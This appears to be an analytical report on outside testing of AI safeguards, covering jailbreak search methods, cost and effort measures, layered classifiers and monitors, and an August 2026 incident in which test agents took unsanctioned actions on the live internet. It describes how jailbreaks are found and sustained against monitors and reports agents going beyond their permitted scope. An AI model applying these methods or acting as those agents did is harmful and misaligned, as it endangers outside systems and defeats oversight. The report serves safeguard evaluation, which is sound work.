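A single window shortly before release is the simplest arrangement. If nothing changes during the window, the tester can report how many hours of testing a specific version received. But developers often work on their safeguards until launch. If the developer replaces a classifier after 30 of the tester's 40 hours, the new version has had only ten hours of testing, and a report that gives the total as 40 is misleading. Freezing the system avoids this problem, but it leaves known weaknesses open until the window closes, and the developer then releases the repairs untested.

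In 2024 AISI was considering gaining time by doing most of its testing on a "proxy", an earlier model similar enough to the one the developer planned to release. How similar it had to be was an open scientific question. Proxies seem less suitable for safeguard tests than for capability tests, because a developer can replace a classifier in the last week before release without changing the model. Tests on the proxy would then be a poor guide to what the new classifier blocks, even though they would still be a good guide to the model's capabilities.

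In repeated rounds, the developer can keep the system unchanged during each round and repair it in between, so that each result applies to a known version. Comparisons between rounds are still less reliable than they look. By the third round, the testers know the system, and a faster jailbreak may reflect their experience more than any weakness in the latest version. The developer may also have improved only at stopping these testers. The last repair goes untested unless the two sides schedule a final round after it. With GPT-5.6, AISI succeeded in every round before launch, so there was no evidence from those rounds that the repairs were enough.

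In September 2025, AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI each published an account of their work together. Anthropic described a relationship that began with consultations and grew to give the British and American institutes access to models at various stages of development. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* credited both companies with giving it in-depth access, including non-public tools and details of safeguards. OpenAI described joint red-teaming of its safeguards against biological misuse, security tests of whole products, and rapid feedback loops for fixing vulnerabilities.

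According to LLMBase, a website that summarises AI news, AISI worked from May to August 2025 with prototypes of OpenAI's safeguards and versions of the model with certain guardrails removed, and could see some of OpenAI's internal safety monitoring. LLMBase says AISI filed more than a dozen vulnerability reports, which led to engineering fixes, better policy enforcement and extra training for classifiers. Much of AISI's 2024 list was therefore in place within a year. However, the primary accounts all come from the participants, who had reason to present the partnership as a success.

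Findings from early access to prototypes are more useful to the developer because the design is still easy to change, but they may concern a safeguard that never reaches the public.

Some weaknesses appear only after release. In 2024 AISI listed changes that should prompt a new test, such as connecting a model to web search, allowing longer inputs or letting customers fine-tune it. The list also included outside developments, such as newly discovered ways around safeguards. A tester who finishes before launch cannot cover these later developments. OpenAI says that testing of GPT-5.6 continues in deployment and that the company has a rapid response team.

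With continuous testing, attackers can use the product at the same time as testers, and the product may change without notice. If a jailbreak works on Monday and fails on Thursday, the developer may have changed a classifier, or the tester may have been unlucky with a jailbreak that fails half the time. The tester needs a version label on every attempt to tell these apart. Without those labels, continuous testing can still expose individual weaknesses, but it can't show whether the safeguards are improving.

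The developer can combine the three arrangements by freezing the system for each round of testing before release, holding the last of these rounds after the last planned repair, and then letting outsiders test again whenever it changes the product.

A government can disrupt any such schedule. The White House asked for an American review to come first, and ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites a Politico report that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. If the release date stays the same, such a review leaves AISI with less time, perhaps none. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release, but ITPro says Anthropic left the institute out of pre-release testing for the first time with Mythos 5.1.

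### The July 2026 incident at AISI

The agreement also has to cover the test environment. In late July 2026 AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks where an agent has to solve a security challenge such as finding a protected piece of data. It tested seven models on them in 122 runs. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure capability, and had given the agents access to the open internet so they could download tools as a human attacker would.

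AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) discloses that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs. AISI's investigation found no resulting real-world harm, but AISI said that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on the vigilance of people outside the institute.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (about 3%). These percentages are poor estimates of how often such models overstep, because most of the actions came from one sustained line of activity and some later runs used material that earlier runs had left on the public internet. The open connection had therefore damaged the measurement as well as the containment, since the runs were not independent.

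AISI had allowed internet access on purpose, so no agent broke out of its sandbox. The main failures were in the test conditions. OpenAI's *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (2026) notes that the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and several they could not, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the permitted scope. This fault explains only part of what happened, because agents in some other runs went out of scope despite having the instructions they needed.

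Nobody was watching the runs live. The activity began on 25 July, but AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic only on the morning of the 28th. Staff then contained the incident within about an hour. AISI concedes that it had not reconsidered the risk of internet access quickly enough as models improved. There had been a small warning. OpenAI mentions in its 9 July system card that Sol had set off a security alert at AISI by running code on an outside service during an impossible task.

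Other testers have tried to keep their models offline and failed. On 29 July Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI, reported that a set-up mistake had connected a supposedly isolated test to the internet. The fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, which the model then attacked. According to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*, Anthropic also attributed three incidents of its own to a misconfigured environment at an outside evaluator. A promise of isolation in the agreement is therefore not enough, and someone should check before the first run that the environment cannot reach the internet.

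The AISI runs tested capabilities, but safeguard testers face the same hazard whenever they succeed, because a universal jailbreak that keeps working through a long hacking task leaves the model much like one with its classifiers off. The environment should therefore be able to contain an unprotected model, even if every safeguard is on when the test starts.

### Tighter isolation and its cost

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had finished the first phase of its security work and could resume most testing. It had tightened controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run, and reassessed the design of the tests and their environments. Internet access had been standard in AISI's cyber tests, but staff now have to justify giving it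 to an agent. In its incident report, AISI had also promised more checks that a task is correctly specified and that an agent can solve it by the intended route.

The developers changed their terms too. OpenAI said in August that it would review how it agrees the scope of outside tests and assesses requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. It also planned to set expectations for isolation, monitoring, handling passwords and other credentials, and when to stop a test, and to clarify whom a tester must notify when something goes wrong. Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models for several weeks, then resumed them with a classifier that checks whether a model is probing or trying to escape its environment, or has unexpectedly gained internet access. According to CNA, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

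If such an emergency stop ends a run at the 150th turn, the jailbreak has not necessarily failed, because the released product may not have one. The tester should record the run as cut short and note the number of turns reached. Counting it as a success for the safeguards would make them look better than they are.

Isolation also makes tests less realistic. AISI had allowed internet access because attackers have it. Without it, testers have to supply tools in advance, and the agent cannot download any they left out. A run might then fail because of a missing tool rather than the safeguards. Testers can check this by running the same task in the same environment with the safeguards off. If the model still fails, the cause may be the environment or the difficulty of the task.

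Simulation can replace some of what the open internet offered. In September AISI reported simulated tests in which GPT-6 Astra carried out one type of unsanctioned attack more often than earlier OpenAI models. But a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is in a simulation. AISI could not establish how far the agents in July believed they were in a fictional scenario, so even a test on the real internet does not settle whether a model believes its situation is real.

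A realistic simulation is also slow to build. AISI spent five months on the network that the two GPT-6 models broke through. *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that a model solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI still had to compromise. Help Net Security reports that it turned off a built-in Windows security feature, which worked poorly on simulated computers running inside other simulated computers. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users. A mistake in the router's set-up also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The test became public two months after AISI announced its security changes, so careful preparation evidently doesn't remove every fault.

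Nobody can build such a range within a 36-day window, so the tester needs it before the developer hands over the model. Any faults found later use up testing time. AISI's practice in 2024 was to design, review and approve its experiments, and draft the form of its report, before it began setting up the model for testing.

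## Conducting the search and measuring the effort it takes

Once the testing window opens, the testers look for leads, which are any signs of a weakness, such as a single answer to a request the model should have refused. Most leads work on only one request, so a team has to find many of them with little effort and quickly work out which ones might be developed into a universal jailbreak.

### Where leads come from

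AISI's red team combines experts with automated search. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes four of its experts trying to get instructions for a biological weapon from a chatbot in the spring of 2026. The chatbot refused when they asked in various ways, but eventually gave a detailed answer after they ran a custom program that sent it thousands of prompts. Experts can read a refusal, guess the reason for it, and use a program to try far more variations on that guess than they could by hand. When the program gets an answer, they still have to find out whether the same method works on other requests. Developers, including OpenAI, also run automated searches.

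Competitions and bounties bring in people from outside the testing institutes. AISI held a competition with Gray Swan, an AI security company, in which the public attacked AI agents. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, which produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, or about one for every 29 attempts. The number of different methods must be much smaller, because an entrant who finds a trick can reuse it.

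Experts can reuse the best entries. The AI Security Institute (AISI) selected attacks from the competition, measured how often they worked on models of differing ability, and published the comparison in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Scores on a standard science benchmark explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. AISI concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much work developers put into them, so a developer cannot assume that a more capable model will be harder to jailbreak.

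A lead from someone outside these programmes may never reach the developer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that each company has a different channel for reports and that non-disclosure agreements stop researchers from publishing. Searching for jailbreaks usually breaks the developer's usage policy, and the legal protection that companies offer to people who report ordinary security flaws often excludes jailbreaks. Researchers who fear losing their accounts or facing legal action therefore have good reason not to report what they find.

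### Widening a lead or looking for another

Suppose a team has 40 hours and in the fifth hour finds a method that works on one request. It should first try the method unchanged on a few requests from other parts of the query set. If the method fails on all of them, the team has lost only a few minutes. If it works on most, the team should spend the next hours extending it to more requests. A method that works on two requests out of eight is harder to judge, since it might need one more idea or might never improve, and the team could spend the other 35 hours finding out. One way to limit the loss is to set a fixed time for working on the method, say four hours, and renew it only if the method has come to cover more requests. Meanwhile, at least one person should keep looking for other approaches.

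FAR.AI faced the same choice in an automated search when it tested 1,500 combinations of known techniques for its leaderboard. Running every combination on all 360 requests would have taken 540,000 attempts per model. The first screen used eight requests per domain and took 60,000. If the grader makes no mistakes, a combination that works on 75% of a domain's requests has about a 97% chance of passing the screen, while one that works on 20% has about a 6% chance. The screen therefore removes most of the weak combinations and loses few of the good ones, using a ninth of the attempts.

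Timm and colleagues also calculated how the length of the screen affects an attacker's cost of finding just one universal jailbreak. For Grok 4.5, the median cost across the five domains is $925 if every candidate gets a full test of about 100 requests. Screening candidates with three requests first lowers the cost to $122. With a screen of 30 requests, the cost rises to $323 because screening becomes the main expense.

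Of the screens tried, testing each candidate on three requests took the least effort, but it would discard about 16% of the candidates that work on 75% of requests. An attacker can accept that loss with Grok, where many other candidates work, but a tester whose system has only one or two weaknesses can't risk missing them and should test each candidate on more requests.

Teams also tend to reuse techniques that have worked for them before. To cover many kinds of attack, FAR.AI had its expert divide 500 of the combinations evenly among 23 basic strategies. An even split suits a comparison of developers. A team that needs only one jailbreak would do better to focus on its most promising approach, provided it has searched widely enough to know which one that is.

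### When to stop

A team can stop as soon as it finds a jailbreak that meets the agreed threshold. Stopping then gives the time to the first success, but doesn't show how many other jailbreaks the team would have found. If the developer needs to know about as many weaknesses as possible, the team should report the first jailbreak at once and use the remaining time to look for a different one.

Effort is harder to record when the search ends without a success. Suppose a team gives each of five systems up to ten hours. It breaks three of them, after two, four and six hours, and fails to break the other two. The average over the successes is four hours, but this leaves out the two strongest systems. If the team counts each failure as ten hours, the average for all five is 6.4 hours, which is too low because those two systems would have taken more than ten hours to break. The median is six hours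 regardless of how much longer they would have taken.

The team should set the limit on testing effort before it starts. If testers may stop whenever they feel discouraged, they will spend fewer hours on a system that frustrates them early than on one where they keep seeing promising results. A finding of "no jailbreak found" may then reflect the testers' patience more than the strength of the safeguards.

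### From ten minutes to seven hours

AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested for the Trends Report, which came out in December 2025 and covers two years of work. The jailbreaks drew out prohibited information almost as accurate as what a similarly capable model with no safeguards would give. Because AISI jailbroke every system, it compared their strength by how much expert time each one took to jailbreak.

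The AI Security Institute's best-known comparison is between two leading systems released six months apart. Finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took an expert about 10 minutes on the earlier system and more than seven hours on the later one, roughly 40 times as long. The Institute attributes progress of this kind to additional layers of safeguards, such as Anthropic's classifiers, and to developers' greater efforts to find and repair universal jailbreaks.

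Part of the 40-fold rise in expert time comes from the difference between looking up an attack and inventing one. On the earlier system, the expert used an attack that was already public, so the 10 minutes exclude the time someone else had spent inventing it. The later system required a new attack. That requirement protects the public, because most would-be attackers can only look up existing attacks, but the ratio overstates how much harder it became to invent one.

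AISI also did not name the two systems. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the rise as happening "between model generations", which suggests an older and a newer model from one company, but AISI's own account doesn't establish that. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, gave about 30 minutes for one developer's latest model and five hours for another's. If the two systems came from different companies, a similar difference between developers could explain much of the rise.

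The time needed also varied widely between domains. Davies said the model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse took about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Safeguards were also uneven within a domain, and some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. The 40-fold figure therefore applies to one of the best-defended domains on one of the best-defended systems.

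The later evidence is more scattered. The Indian Express reports that AISI has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested, and that it needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot at the time. AISI also often broke GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards within hours. The AISI results that The Jakarta Post reported in December 2026 do not belong in this series, because AISI ran those models without safeguards.

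Defenses may have improved even though the search took seven hours in 2025 and six in 2026. The 2025 figure was for biology and the 2026 figure for hacking, which had received less protection in the earlier systems. The testers had also improved. Davies said that whenever defenders make progress, his team responds with more sophisticated attacks. If both sides improve at the same rate, the hours stay the same, although an attacker with last year's methods would now fail.

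### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI measured effort in dollars and attacked every company's model with the same set of jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues assembled 67 techniques, most of them adapted from research papers, public code and online forums. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways. FAR.AI drew 1,000 combinations at random and had one experienced red-teamer specify another 500. It ran the tests in the weeks beginning 29 June and 13 July 2026.

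| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided combinations | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 448 | 249 | 0 | 0 |
| Average cost of finding one by random search | $58 | $278 | Over $14,000 | Over $14,000 |

The figures for Fable 5 and Sol are statistical lower bounds on the cost of finding a jailbreak with this method, if one exists. Their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, yielded no universal jailbreaks either. FAR.AI ran the first screen on Fable 5 and Sol at a medium reasoning setting. Models are generally easier to jailbreak at lower settings, so the lack of jailbreaks in Fable 5 and Sol isn't due to an unusually protective configuration.

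The totals depend heavily on the mix of random and expert-guided combinations. On Grok, 6.3% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert's. At those rates, FAR.AI would have found about 95 universal jailbreaks in Grok with 1,500 random combinations and about 1,150 with 1,500 expert-guided ones. The 448 jailbreaks also don't represent 448 separate flaws, because many of them share most of their parts. The ranking of the models is much more reliable, since random search and expert guidance both put Grok and Gemini far behind the other two. The models' weak domains were also largely the same under either method.

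The weaker models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were strong only in biology, where FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either. Grok 4.5 did better than Grok 4.3 in biology but not in the other four domains. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that $58 was enough for an attack on Grok that worked in every domain, but the paper gives $58 as the average cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain.

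Along with the ranking, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Under Version 1.0, no known or easily discovered variant of these jailbreaks should reliably get practical help from a model in any of the five domains. FAR.AI argues that a developer that fails has left out defences that its competitors already use and have publicly described. It recommends several independent layers, including monitors of the model's reasoning and internal activity. Passing is much less informative than failing because the standard leaves out whole classes of attack, and FAR.AI doesn't present a pass as proof of security.

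Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, said the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's security, because jailbreaks differ in severity. His objection has some merit, since FAR.AI checked whether answers were specific and relevant but not whether they were accurate or how much they would help an attacker. But differences in severity would hardly explain a gap of 249 to none. Anthropic credited its result to sustained investment in safeguards. OpenAI and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, did not answer a reporter's request for comment.

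The security company F5 ranks models separately, using its own tests. Fable 5 entered that ranking in August at the top for security and Grok 4.5 entered at the bottom, according to F5's *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* (2026). This agreement with FAR.AI's results makes it less likely that FAR.AI's choice of techniques produced the order. FAR.AI has promised to update its leaderboard as new models appear, but the July results do not cover later models such as GPT-6 Astra.

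### Hours, dollars and computing time

The hours experts spend searching for a jailbreak measure the scarcest resource in a serious test, but they depend on what the testers already know and how much access they have. One tester could take 10 minutes to break a system, and another with different experience could take seven hours to break the same one. Davies calls time to attack "a pretty rough metric".

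Testers could separate their own progress from the developer's by attacking an old system again with current methods. Suppose the old system took seven hours to jailbreak in 2025 and takes one hour now, while its successor takes seven. The testers have become faster, and the successor is stronger even though it takes as long to jailbreak as the old system did in 2025. For the repeat test, the team would have to set aside what it remembers about the old system or give the job to colleagues who had never tested it.

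FAR.AI's dollar figures count only what the developer charges for use of the model. If a company halved its prices, the measured cost of jailbreaking its model would also halve, even with no change in its safeguards. The figures also leave out the work of building the toolkit and the time of the expert who specified the 500 combinations. At a hypothetical rate of $100 an hour, one eight-hour day of that expert's time would cost $800, nearly 14 times the $58 for Grok. FAR.AI acknowledges that its figures are for an attacker who already has its tools, and offers them as a comparison of difficulty.

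The estimated cost of a jailbreak depends on the assumptions about the attacker, even when the data are the same. The $58 figure is total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues prefer to model an attacker who needs only one jailbreak, screens candidates cheaply, and stops at the first that passes a full test. They also correct for near-duplicates, because ten versions of one idea are less useful to the attacker than ten different ideas. On this measure, the median cost across domains is $164 for Grok and $393 for Gemini. Without the screening step, the medians are $925 and about $3,300.

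All of these measures rank the models in the same order, but the size of the gap varies. The lower bound for Fable 5 and Sol is about 245 times Grok's $58, 87 times its $164 and 15 times its $925. FAR.AI's headline claim of a gap of "over a hundredfold" therefore depends on the simplest of the three calculations. The real gap could be larger than any of these ratios, because nobody knows what a jailbreak of Fable 5 or Sol would cost.

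The choice of measure can reverse the order of domains within one model. Cyber is Grok's weakest domain by average cost, at $24 per jailbreak. But for an attacker who screens and stops at the first success, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which FAR.AI broke Grok, at $206, and chemistry is the cheapest, at $102. A company using these figures to decide what to repair first could therefore choose either cyber or chemistry, depending on the measure.

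Computing time and the number of attempts are natural measures for an automated search, but both depend on the choice of techniques. Random search on Grok needed about 16 combinations for each universal jailbreak, while the expert's selection needed about 1.3 against the same safeguards. The expert's knowledge saved computing time, but the count does not include that knowledge. A tester who already has a working attack needs only enough attempts to confirm it.

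Every attempt gives the developer another chance to notice the attack, so the number of attempts indicates the risk of detection in a way that hours and dollars don't. The developer would probably notice thousands of automated prompts from one ordinary account long before their cost became a problem for the attacker. An attack that an expert finds by hand in six hours and 50 attempts may therefore be more dangerous than one that a program finds in six minutes and 50,000 attempts. If a report gives the hours, charges and attempts, along with the tools and access the testers had at the start, readers can judge which of these would limit a particular attacker.

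### How a model can pass a fixed test and fall to experts

AISI broke GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards, while all 1,500 of FAR.AI's combinations failed. AISI's inside access explains only part of the difference. FAR.AI's attacks were also static, meaning that each was fixed in advance and not adapted to the model's answers.

A static test counts a near miss as a failure. Suppose a tester tries 100 fixed attacks on a system with two layers, a model and a monitor. Ten get past only the model, ten others would get past only the monitor, and none gets past both. The score is 0 out of 100, the same as if every attack had failed at both layers. A tester who can see which layer stopped each attempt and adapt the attacks in response has 20 partial successes to build on.

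The 1,500 combinations sampled are also a tiny fraction of the 100 million possible. If one in 10,000 of these worked against Sol, there would be 10,000 working combinations, and a random draw of 1,000 would still miss all of them about 90% of the time. Expert selection improves the odds, but FAR.AI's expert chose the 500 combinations without tailoring them to a particular model. FAR.AI expects that tailoring them would have produced more jailbreaks.

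Timm and colleagues left out methods that learn from the target's replies because these need a new search against each live model, which is affordable for a handful of requests but too expensive for a sweep of this size. They acknowledge that such methods, including one that Davies and colleagues published in 2026, can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where static attacks tend to stop making progress. The leaderboard therefore omits the kind of attack most likely to change the results for Fable 5 and Sol.

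Developers can also prepare for a public set of attacks. They read the same papers and forums as FAR.AI and often block the exact wording of widely circulated attacks, so FAR.AI adapted the techniques instead of copying them. FAR.AI also gave the companies an unredacted version of its report before publication and suggests that its method could generate data for training safeguards. A company that trains on such data will do better in the next edition and protect its users better from common attacks. But its score will overstate its progress against attacks outside the set, unless FAR.AI keeps adding techniques that developers haven't seen.

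Expert testing, by contrast, is hard for another team to repeat. Raconteur reports that OpenAI and Anthropic objected to the lack of common standards between the British and American institutes. A fixed set of attacks allows fair comparisons between companies and reveals neglect cheaply, while experts who adapt their attacks more closely imitate a determined attacker. It makes sense to run the fixed set first. FAR.AI suggests that governments could use it to decide where to spend limited testing budgets. If public techniques can break a system for $58, AISI does not need to spend weeks showing that it can be broken.

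## Testing whether a jailbreak holds through a long agentic task

Success on the query set shows that a jailbreak can produce separate answers. To find out whether it would also help someone through an entire attack, testers give the model a complete prohibited task to do as an agent, leave the safeguards on, and let the run continue until the model finishes or something stops it. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of AISI defines universal jailbreaks as ones that let users carry out harmful processes requiring many interactions with a model, as opposed to getting it to say something toxic once.

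A single prohibited answer is weak evidence that a jailbreak will hold through a long agentic task. Safeguards can intervene at every turn, and the model may refuse midway, when the files and tool results it has collected make the purpose of the work plain. A jailbreak designed for one question may also stop working. In an Anthropic study, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) first tried some existing jailbreaks on a research agent without adapting them. The jailbreaks disguised only the opening instruction, and the agent did the rest of its work in plain text that a monitor would have flagged. Even if nothing blocks a run, it may fail because the jailbreak has made the model worse at the task. Each trial also costs far more to run and grade than a chat message does, so testers can afford fewer of them.

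### How the chances multiply

Suppose that each turn gets past the safeguards with probability 0.99, independently of the others, and that one block ends the run. A 200-turn task then finishes with probability 0.99^200, or about 13%. At 0.95 per turn, the rate in the earlier example, a 100-turn task finishes about 0.6% of the time. An attacker would need a pass rate of about 99.65% per turn, or about one block in 290 turns, to finish a 200-turn task in half of all runs.

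Tests on separate requests cannot measure pass rates that finely. A method that passes 95% of the time will get through 20 separate requests without a block in 36% of tests. A method with a perfect score on 20 requests may therefore have almost no chance of getting through 100 turns without a block.

The turns may not be independent. For example, another method might work on every turn in half of all runs and fail at the first turn in the rest. It would then finish 50% of tasks, however long they are.

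| Method | 1 turn | 10 turns | 50 turns | 100 turns | 200 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes each turn 99% of the time, independently | 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% | 13% |
| Passes each turn 95% of the time, independently | 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% | Under 0.01% |
| Works fully in half of runs, fails at once in the rest | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The all-or-nothing method does by far the worst of the three on single requests, but the best on any task of 69 turns or more. A universal jailbreak matters because it makes the turns succeed or fail together, as they do with this method. If whatever misled the classifier at turn 1 is still there at turn 2, the classifier will probably make the same mistake again, and the attacker's chances stop shrinking as the task gets longer.

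Real jailbreaks presumably lie between the extremes. Suppose a method passes 99.9% of turns in half of its runs and 90% in the other half. It averages about 95% per turn and finishes 41% of 200-turn tasks. A method with an independent 95% chance of passing each turn would finish fewer than one in 10,000.

Testers can distinguish these patterns by recording the turn at which each run stopped. Out of 100 runs, a method with an independent 99% chance of holding at each turn loses roughly 40 in the first 50 turns and another 24 in the next 50. The all-or-nothing method loses 50 at the start and none afterwards. A report that gives only the share of runs completed omits this timing, which bears directly on whether longer tasks are safer.

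Some evidence suggests that the mistakes of real safeguards are linked. In OpenAI's tests, the GPT-5.6 monitoring system flagged 74.9% of dangerous cybersecurity examples from the prompt, 79.8% from the model's output, and 80.6% overall. If the two checks missed unrelated examples, both would miss only about 5%, and the overall figure would be about 95%. Apparently, the two checks mostly miss the same examples. This assumes that the overall figure includes any example flagged by either check, which seems likely from the numbers, though OpenAI does not say so. The overlap looks smaller in biology, where the system caught 94.8% overall, compared with the 98.7% expected if the misses were unrelated. Both checks look at the same exchange, so these figures are only indirect evidence about successive turns of a long task.

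### OpenAI's CyberGym experiment

Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI tested a jailbreak on long tasks. It first searched for universal jailbreaks with several automated methods, which together used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours (about 80 years) on a single Nvidia A100 chip. It then scored the best universal jailbreak it found on CyberGym, a benchmark built on known flaws in real software. The score is the share of tasks that an attacker could solve with the model while getting past all the safeguards over hundreds of tool calls.

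| Jailbreak | Blocking | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | Off | 83.6% |
| Best one found | Off | 83.0% |
| Best one found | Initial safeguards | 10.0% |
| Best one found | After further mitigations | 0% |

Comparing the two scores with blocking off shows how the jailbreak affects the model's ability. Capability retention, the share of normal performance the model keeps under a jailbreak, was over 99%. Without this comparison, a low score with the safeguards on would be hard to interpret, because the jailbreak itself could have severely impaired the model.

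Only the blocking differed between the 83.0% and 10.0% results, so the gap measures the safeguards as they stood at the time. They stopped about 88% of the tasks that the attacker could otherwise have solved. The remaining 12% could result from very different patterns of blocking. If every task took 200 tool calls and blocks were independent, each call would have a 98.9% chance of passing, and an attacker could raise the completion rate to about 59% by choosing tasks of 50 calls. But the jailbreak may have worked completely on about one task in eight and failed at once on the others, in which case shorter tasks would not help. OpenAI reports the share of tasks solved but not how far the blocked runs got, so outsiders cannot tell which pattern occurred.

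A 10% success rate is also less reassuring for some kinds of attack than for others. Someone who wants to break into one particular bank will usually fail. But the attackers OpenAI worries about include small groups with moderate skills who try the same attack on many poorly defended targets. They may not mind failing nine times out of ten if the attempts are cheap and their accounts aren't banned.

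The fall from 10.0% to 0% isolates the effect of the extra mitigations on this one jailbreak. OpenAI had used the jailbreak to decide what to strengthen, so the result is good evidence that the mitigations worked as intended, but it does not estimate how often another jailbreak would work.

### AISI's jailbreaks of the same model

AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, often within hours. Some worked on long agentic tasks, which OpenAI says include finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits.

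These findings do not contradict OpenAI's 0% figure, which describes one jailbreak after OpenAI had patched the system against it. AISI's jailbreaks were different. An automated search can also run for a long time without covering the ideas a person would try, and AISI's experts had grey-box access and adapted to what they learned. The 700,000 hours measure the amount of searching OpenAI did, but nobody knows what share of the possible jailbreaks that search could have reached.

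The two results also use different standards of success. OpenAI scored its own jailbreak by the share of tasks completed, but for AISI's work it reports only that some jailbreaks allowed long tasks, without giving a completion rate. A jailbreak that let the model solve one CyberGym task in ten would also fit that description. AISI's jailbreaks may therefore have been no more reliable than OpenAI's best one before the repair, though this seems unlikely because AISI succeeded in every round.

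AISI has the stronger evidence on whether a jailbreak that lasts through a long task existed for this model, since one working example is enough to show that it did. AISI also repeatedly found jailbreaks that did not need replacing at each turn, which weakens OpenAI's argument that the effort required for a jailbreak rises exponentially. The CyberGym experiment measures how much a particular repair achieved, which a report of success alone can't show.

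In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it began rolling out in September 2026, OpenAI says that Astra is much more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, "including across longer trajectories". It cites offline tests and both internal and external jailbreak testing. In a separate post, OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for Sol.

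The refusal rates are per request, so what they mean for a long task again depends on how the turns are linked. They imply that 41% of requests got past Sol and 8.5% got past Astra. If each jailbreak either always works or never does, Astra is about five times as hard to jailbreak as Sol, whatever the task's length. If instead a task contained five such requests and each succeeded or failed independently, the task would be completed 1.2% of the time on Sol and 0.0004% on Astra, an improvement of more than two thousandfold. Only tests on complete tasks can show where the real improvement lies between these two figures.

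### How much ability survives

OpenAI's best jailbreak lowered Sol's CyberGym score by less than one point. Researchers call this kind of loss the jailbreak tax, and earlier research had given developers reason to expect a larger one. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) found that jailbreaks reduced a model's usefulness by up to 91% and that greater capability did not reduce the loss. If that still held, a developer could tolerate some jailbreaks because the help they produce would be poor.

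Zhu and colleagues measured the loss again on newer models, from Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 up to Opus 4.6. They collected 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers who had attacked deployed safeguards, and tested them on harmless multiple-choice biology questions from five benchmarks, which stood in for dangerous questions. The loss is the drop in score as a percentage of the score without the jailbreak. On a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, for example, Haiku 4.5 fell from 64.6% to 39.1%, a loss of about 39%, and Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting fell from 92.4% to 87.3%, a loss of about 6%. The average loss across all five benchmarks was 33.1% for Haiku and 7.7% for Opus.

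Most of Opus's remaining loss came from a single benchmark on planning multi-step DNA cloning, where its score dropped from 97.0% to 73.2%. Its average loss on the other four was only about 3.5%. The study tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best score, so its results are probably closer to what a determined attacker could extract than results from a single fixed prompt would be. It covers only Anthropic's models, and most of the jailbreaks it used no longer get past Anthropic's classifiers. But Anthropic had no interest in exaggerating how useful its best models remain when jailbroken.

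The cloning result is a reason not to apply these averages to long tasks. Across the models, jailbreaks reduced performance by 21.8% on the benchmark that needed the most reasoning and by 12.0% on the one that needed the least. Zhu and colleagues suggest that handling a complicated jailbreak competes with the reasoning, and that small errors then build up from step to step. They did not test this explanation, and they call the pattern suggestive because they had only five benchmarks.

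A preliminary test had an agent complete open-ended biology tasks with tools and helper agents. The agent used a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusal training, so refusals should explain little of any drop in the scores. Without a jailbreak, the agent scored 58.6%. Under nine jailbreaks, with 30 tasks for each, the mean loss was 40.0%, compared with 8–15% for the same model on the single-question benchmarks. Losses from individual jailbreaks ranged from 1.7% to 75.6%.

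A small drop in accuracy at each step can cause a loss of that size. If an agent gets each of 100 steps right 99.5% of the time, and one error ruins the task, it finishes 61% of tasks. At 99% per step, it finishes 37%. A single-question test would hardly detect that half-point drop in accuracy, but it reduces the number of tasks the agent finishes by 40%.

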